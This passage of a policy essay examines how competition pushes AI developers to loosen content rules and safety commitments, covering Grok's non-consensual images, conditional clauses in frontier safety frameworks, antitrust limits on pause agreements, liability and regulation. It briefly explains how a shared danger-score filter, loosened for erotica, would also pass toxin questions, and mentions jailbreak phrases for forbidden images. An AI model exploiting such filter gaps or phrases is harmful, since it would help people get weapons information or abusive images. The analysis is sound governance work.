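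One possible gain, a higher company valuation, could outweigh all of this. SpaceX valued xAI at about $250 billion when it bought the company, so even a 1% increase would have been worth $2.5 billion. Musk praised X's growth in users while the images were spreading, according to Dupré. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. That is only a suspicion, and investors could just as easily have valued the company lower because of its legal risk. But the prospect of a higher valuation could make permissiveness rational for an owner even if it never brought in many subscribers.

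Erotica had less to offer OpenAI, relative to its size, than it has to offer a companion app. ChatGPT has perhaps 16 million paying subscribers in the United States. If erotica had raised that number by 2%, OpenAI would have earned about $77 million more a year at $20 a month. That would transform a companion app, but it is small for a company that relies on investors for tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI also sells to cautious businesses, and it could lose more than $77 million if a single large investor or a few big customers hesitated.

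For a small company, the main danger may be losing its payment processor rather than paying a fine. It has few assets for a court to take and may escape regulators' attention for some time, but it can't easily survive without a way to charge customers. Civitai's experience suggests that a company can lose its processor even when most of its content is legal.

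## Do rivals follow, and can developers coordinate?

A permissive developer can put pressure on its rivals even if permissiveness never makes money, because the rivals have to decide how to respond before anyone knows whether it will. The table lists five cases in which a company faced less restrained competitors.

| When | What competitors did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Sega sold *Mortal Kombat* with blood that a code unlocked | Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel a year later |
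| Summer 2025 | xAI gave Grok sexualised companions | OpenAI announced erotica for adults in October, then shelved it |
| January 2026 | Grok undressed real people on request | OpenAI kept its ban on such images |
| February 2026 | Other AI developers kept advancing quickly | Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own |
| February 2026 | OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon contract | Anthropic kept its two limits and went to court |

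Companies moved at least partway toward their competitors in three of these cases and not at all in the other two. These cases are weak evidence of how often rivals follow, because a company that ignores a more permissive competitor rarely makes the news.

Even where a company did follow a competitor, the competitor may not have been the reason. Altman's remark about a "sexbot avatar" suggests that he was thinking about xAI's companions two months before he announced erotica for ChatGPT. But OpenAI was already exploring how to allow sexual content in May 2024, more than a year before those companions appeared, according to the first draft of its *Model Spec*. xAI may have sped up the decision or had no effect on it.

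Developers have also loosened their rules on military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Google may have been following OpenAI, or both companies may have been responding to the same customer.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is the clearest case, because the company blamed competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals carried on, had not yet arisen. It therefore changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, as in economic models where expectations alone can start a race. But a company also has an obvious reason to blame its competitors for an unpopular decision.

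Better evidence of imitation would be an internal document, written before a company loosened its rules, in which it estimated how many customers it would lose to a named rival. Differences between companies would also be evidence. If xAI's companions had put pressure on the industry, developers that depend on consumers should have loosened their rules sooner than those that sell mainly to businesses, and they should have loosened the rules on romance rather than those on other subjects, such as hacking.

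If developers follow rivals in loosening restrictions, they might also follow them in tightening. xAI restricted Grok in January 2026, and OpenAI shelved its erotica plan in March. OpenAI seems to have learned from xAI's trouble rather than copied its new rules, since OpenAI's investors were reportedly alarmed by what had happened to xAI.

### Would looser content rules weaken safeguards against weapons?

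A developer can allow erotica and still refuse to help anyone make nerve gas. Many people want chatbots to be less strict about romance, but hardly any paying customers want help making a biological weapon. Anthropic's newer weapons filters block only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so removing them would please few people.

Developers also tend to set these restrictions in separate documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers catastrophic risks such as chemical weapons and leaves other harms largely to the company's usage policy. Anthropic could rewrite its rules on sexual content without changing the safeguards in this document.

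Pressure to allow erotica could also weaken safeguards against weapons if both rely on the same filter. Suppose a filter gives every request a single danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If the developer raises the limit to 0.7 to allow erotica, a question about toxins that scored 0.6 also gets through. Separate scores for sex and weapons would prevent this, but they take work to build and test. Training a model to refuse less in general could similarly make it answer more dangerous questions.

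Dealing with one kind of misuse can also take staff time away from preventing another. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. If a team that small spends a month dealing with a scandal over sexual images, nobody may be left to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

A company's norms could matter even if it has plenty of staff. xAI promoted a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. In a company that judges every change by such a measure, an engineer who proposes a stricter weapons filter has to justify losing users, even if the filter is unrelated to what most users want.

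The customers who complained about Fable 5 wanted help with harmless work in cybersecurity and biology, fields where Anthropic worries about catastrophic misuse. A rival that refused less could attract these customers, and Anthropic might then relax a filter that also stops attackers. Competition over security tools is more likely than competition over erotica to weaken protection against weapons.

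### Promises that depend on rivals

Three leading developers have made some of their safeguards against catastrophic risks depend on what other developers do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on such risks, that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

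OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. A careless rival might give OpenAI a reason to relax a voluntary safeguard, but not one the law requires.

Google DeepMind stated a broader condition in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions do much less good if the rest of the field does not take them.

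Anthropic used to promise more. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, it separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. The July version keeps this division and includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

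- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay its own models until it does.
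- If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

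These commitments don't cover the situation in which competition would probably be fiercest, when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is close behind. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but customers and regulators can't hold it to a pause it hasn't promised.

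OpenAI's clause allows it to do less when a rival is careless. Anthropic's second and third commitments apply when rivals are careful, and they require Anthropic to do more. OpenAI's clause is easier to check in one respect, because it depends on a public release and OpenAI has promised to say when it invokes the clause. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

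### Does one developer's restraint reduce the danger?

Anthropic argues in its defence that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

If a careful developer withdraws its model, the number of serious incidents could rise because its users may move to a less careful rival. In an invented example, two developers have 10 million users each. The careful one's model contributes to one serious incident per million users and the careless one's to five, for a total of 60. If the careful developer withdraws its model and 80% of its users move to the careless one, the careless developer has 18 million users and the total rises to 90. Withdrawing reduces the total only if fewer than 20% of the users move.

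This argument is much weaker for content rules, because a developer can refuse to make sexual images of real people without withdrawing its product or turning away a customer's other business. If the person gets the same image elsewhere, the harm is about the same as if the developer had made it, and if the person gives up, there is less harm. Grok's lead over the specialist sites suggests that many people give up, or never try, when getting such an image takes effort.

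Critics object that each of the clauses weakens the others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 8, 8 and 4 out of 10. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. If the second had made its precautions depend on what others did, it would then have a better excuse to lower them too. The least careful developer would have lowered standards across the industry even though nobody had been persuaded that those standards were wrong.

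OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition. OpenAI also doesn't promise in its clause to restore the stricter requirements if the rival improves.

Conditional promises can still help when developers would prefer to be careful as long as others are too. In the model by Choi and colleagues, both firms can rush only because each expects the other to. A believable promise to match a careful rival could change those expectations. Anthropic's second commitment resembles such a promise, but it would work only if competitors showed convincingly that they had contained the risk and if Anthropic's promise were firm enough for them to believe.

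Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blames the companies for the pressure they now cite. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Voluntary promises

A promise changes a developer's incentives only if the developer would lose something by breaking it. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

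Voluntary promises also do not bind companies that never make them. In September 2024, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others promised the White House that they would guard against their models producing sexual images of people without their consent. xAI did not join them, and its Grok later produced millions of such images.

A newer agreement includes more of the industry. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This time xAI joined, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's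 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Because the accord concerns advanced AI in general, it does not replace a rule on sexual images.

Outside checks can make a promise harder to break. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could see whether the developer kept its commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.

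Amodei's second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. His third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development.

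OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different approach that month, in which each developer would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a model with a lower loss tends to be stronger. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

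In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures, a kind of data labs rarely share. But Kaplan pointed to drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve problems and be helpful. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

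These proposals address how fast models should improve rather than what they should be allowed to produce. A developer could respect every limit on loss and still sell a chatbot that generates fake nude images of strangers. But evaluators inside the companies could detect some of the effects of commercial pressure as it spreads, such as a safety team losing most of its staff.

### Competing to be careful

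Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

If that is right, some restrictions help a developer recruit researchers even though they don't help it attract chatbot customers. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may claim to care about whatever practice the company is known for. That would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to build powerful AI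 while trying to make the race safer.

Careful companies can also influence the law. Williams and Freund say company frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Such laws can require competitors to adopt practices that one company started voluntarily.

### Shared standards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a place to work on common safety practices. This can make strict policies easier to maintain. If one company discovers a phrase that tricks models into producing forbidden images and tells the others, they can block it without having to find it themselves. A shared and more accurate filter would also block fewer harmless requests, so strict developers would lose fewer customers.

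Making safeguards cheaper does not get a company to adopt them if it doesn't want them. xAI did not need a better method to know that its public account was producing images that undressed people. A shared standard restrains such a company only if customers, insurers or gatekeepers require it.

Video game ratings are a useful precedent because labels for parents made Nintendo more willing to sell violent games. AI developers could similarly agree on how to check ages and label adult products, while each decides whether to offer erotica. Such a standard might make lawful content more widely available while still excluding sexual images of real people who have not consented.

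### Antitrust law

Competing companies can't freely agree to restrict what they sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason for them.

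Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development risks falling into this stricter category, because the companies would agree not to develop or release products. Even under the more lenient test, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the US Supreme Court rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public.

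The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is riskier but defensible. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk.

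To trust a pause, companies need firm commitments, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. These features also make the pause look like an illegal agreement, because a plaintiff could use them to show that an agreement exists.

Amodei published his September essay on the 12th, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

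*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A court may well decide that executives praising the same essay does not amount to an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even open discussion, since a losing defendant can owe three times the damages.

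AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

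It is reasonable to suspect commercial self-interest when a leading developer proposes a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, although it could also give competitors time to catch up.

Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects views on whether current law is enough or agencies should give clearer guidance. Felstead worried in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust cases could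 deter companies even from sharing information and testing models together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into what competitors may do together.

Agreements on content rules would raise similar antitrust questions. If the largest developers agreed not to sell erotica, they would be withholding a lawful product that many adults want, and a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output. An agreement to block sexual images of real people who have not consented should be much easier to defend, at least where making or sharing the images is already illegal. Competitors have little legitimate interest in selling something their customers cannot legally use.

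Apple can impose a common rule without an agreement among developers. Each developer separately accepts the App Store's ban on non-consensual intimate images as a condition of reaching iPhone users. This avoids much of the antitrust problem, but the rule's strength depends on Apple's willingness to remove a popular app that breaks it.

### Liability

Lawsuits can change incentives without an agreement between competitors. In the earlier example, two developers earned most of their money from consumers. A developer that loosened its rules alone took 9 from its rival and faced only 2 in expected legal costs, so both loosened. If expected legal costs were more than 9, each would do better by staying strict, whatever the other did.

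This works only if the courts can reach both developers. If one has few assets or operates from a country where victims can't sue, it can loosen its rules and take 9 from the other. The strict developer will not follow, because its legal costs would be higher than what it has lost, but the customers it lost will have moved to the company against which the law protects them least.

Choi and colleagues calculated how much liability a single developer should bear if it is to release technology only when society gains. The share of the harm it pays for should equal its profit as a share of the combined benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain twice as much as the developer earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would be too strict, because it receives only part of the benefit.

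That reasoning is harsher on developers when users make sexual images of people without their consent. If a court or legislature gives no weight to the user's enjoyment, there is no consumer benefit to set against the harm, and the developer should pay for all of it.

Developers are likely to pay for much less than the full harm. Many victims never learn that an image exists, and others can't afford to sue or don't want to draw attention to it. If one victim in 50 recovers damages, a developer would need to pay 50 times the harm in each successful case to cover the full cost. Lawsuits by state attorneys general can make up part of the difference because they don't depend on each victim coming forward.

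Even perfectly designed liability rules may not stop a race. Choi and colleagues found that competing firms can still release too early to gain a head start, and that governments have few tools for reducing that advantage. They suggest that direct regulation may be necessary. Amodei also doesn't think liability is enough by itself, but he wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

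### Laws that bind every developer

A law can remove the reason to follow a permissive rival, because the rival has to obey it too. It also solves the antitrust problem. Felstead notes that companies that stop work because a statute requires it are not conspiring with each other.

Much of the existing law on sexual images covers the people who share them rather than the companies whose models make them. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty had not begun when Grok's images spread, and even now it applies only after an image is published and someone complains. Someone who uses a private app to undress a photograph of a colleague may never publish the result.

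A law could require developers to take reasonable steps to keep their products from making such images and to test whether those steps work. A regulator could check the safeguards by submitting photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. If a developer failed, the regulator could order it to turn off photo editing until it fixed the problem, rather than wait years for damages.

A strict developer would then have less to fear from competitors, because they would be paying for filters too. It could compete by making its filters more accurate, so that customers could edit holiday photos or medical images without needless refusals. The law would need a reasonably precise standard, since a developer that feared punishment for a single mistake might refuse to edit any picture of a person.

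A similar law against erotica would be harder to justify, because it would mostly protect adults who had chosen to read it. Governments could instead require age checks and let developers decide whether the remaining market was worth serving. Some developers would permit erotica and others would not, but this need not lead to a race to the bottom on harmful uses.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments test and audit advanced models for catastrophic risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, and block the release of unsafe models. Such a rule would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic would no longer need to make its safeguards depend on theirs.

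### Open-weight and foreign developers

The main difficulty for any agreement or law is that some developers will remain outside it. Volunteers have published thousands of altered open-weight models, and Abliteration built its product on a Chinese developer's model. A strict American developer could therefore lose customers to a permissive product even if every leading American lab signed the same agreement.

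This matters most when a single failure could be catastrophic. If one freely available model could give a small group the help it needed to build a biological weapon, safeguards on all the other models would provide little protection. A rule that covered 95% of the market would reduce the danger by far less than 95%.

Sexual images are different because the harm grows roughly with the number of images. A rule that stopped most of them would spare most of the victims, even if some people still ran an altered model at home. For example, Civitai's ban on models of real people seems to have made those models harder to find, though it did not eliminate them.

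Governments also have some power over foreign and open-weight products. They can require foreign companies that sell in their country to follow local law, and they can impose legal duties on the app stores, payment firms and hosting companies that bring a model to ordinary users. These measures could keep a replacement product from reaching millions of people who would never install a model themselves, though they would not stop a determined programmer.

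Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that weakening safeguards to gain a lead in AI is not worthwhile, because capabilities spread too quickly for the lead to last. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri is responding to the common objection that a country that regulates its developers will fall behind its rivals.

But that evidence supports the objection in one way, because if foreign models are almost as good, customers lose little by switching to a more permissive one. Abiri's figures are also from early 2025, and a small benchmark gap may hide larger differences in everyday use. His argument is therefore stronger as a case against giving up safeguards for the sake of national power than as a response to the worry that some customers will leave.

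Amodei thinks the United States has room to slow down partly because it can restrict China's access to advanced chips. He would combine those controls with safety talks, and he welcomed an agreement between the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not stop a developer in either country from offering customers a less restricted chatbot.
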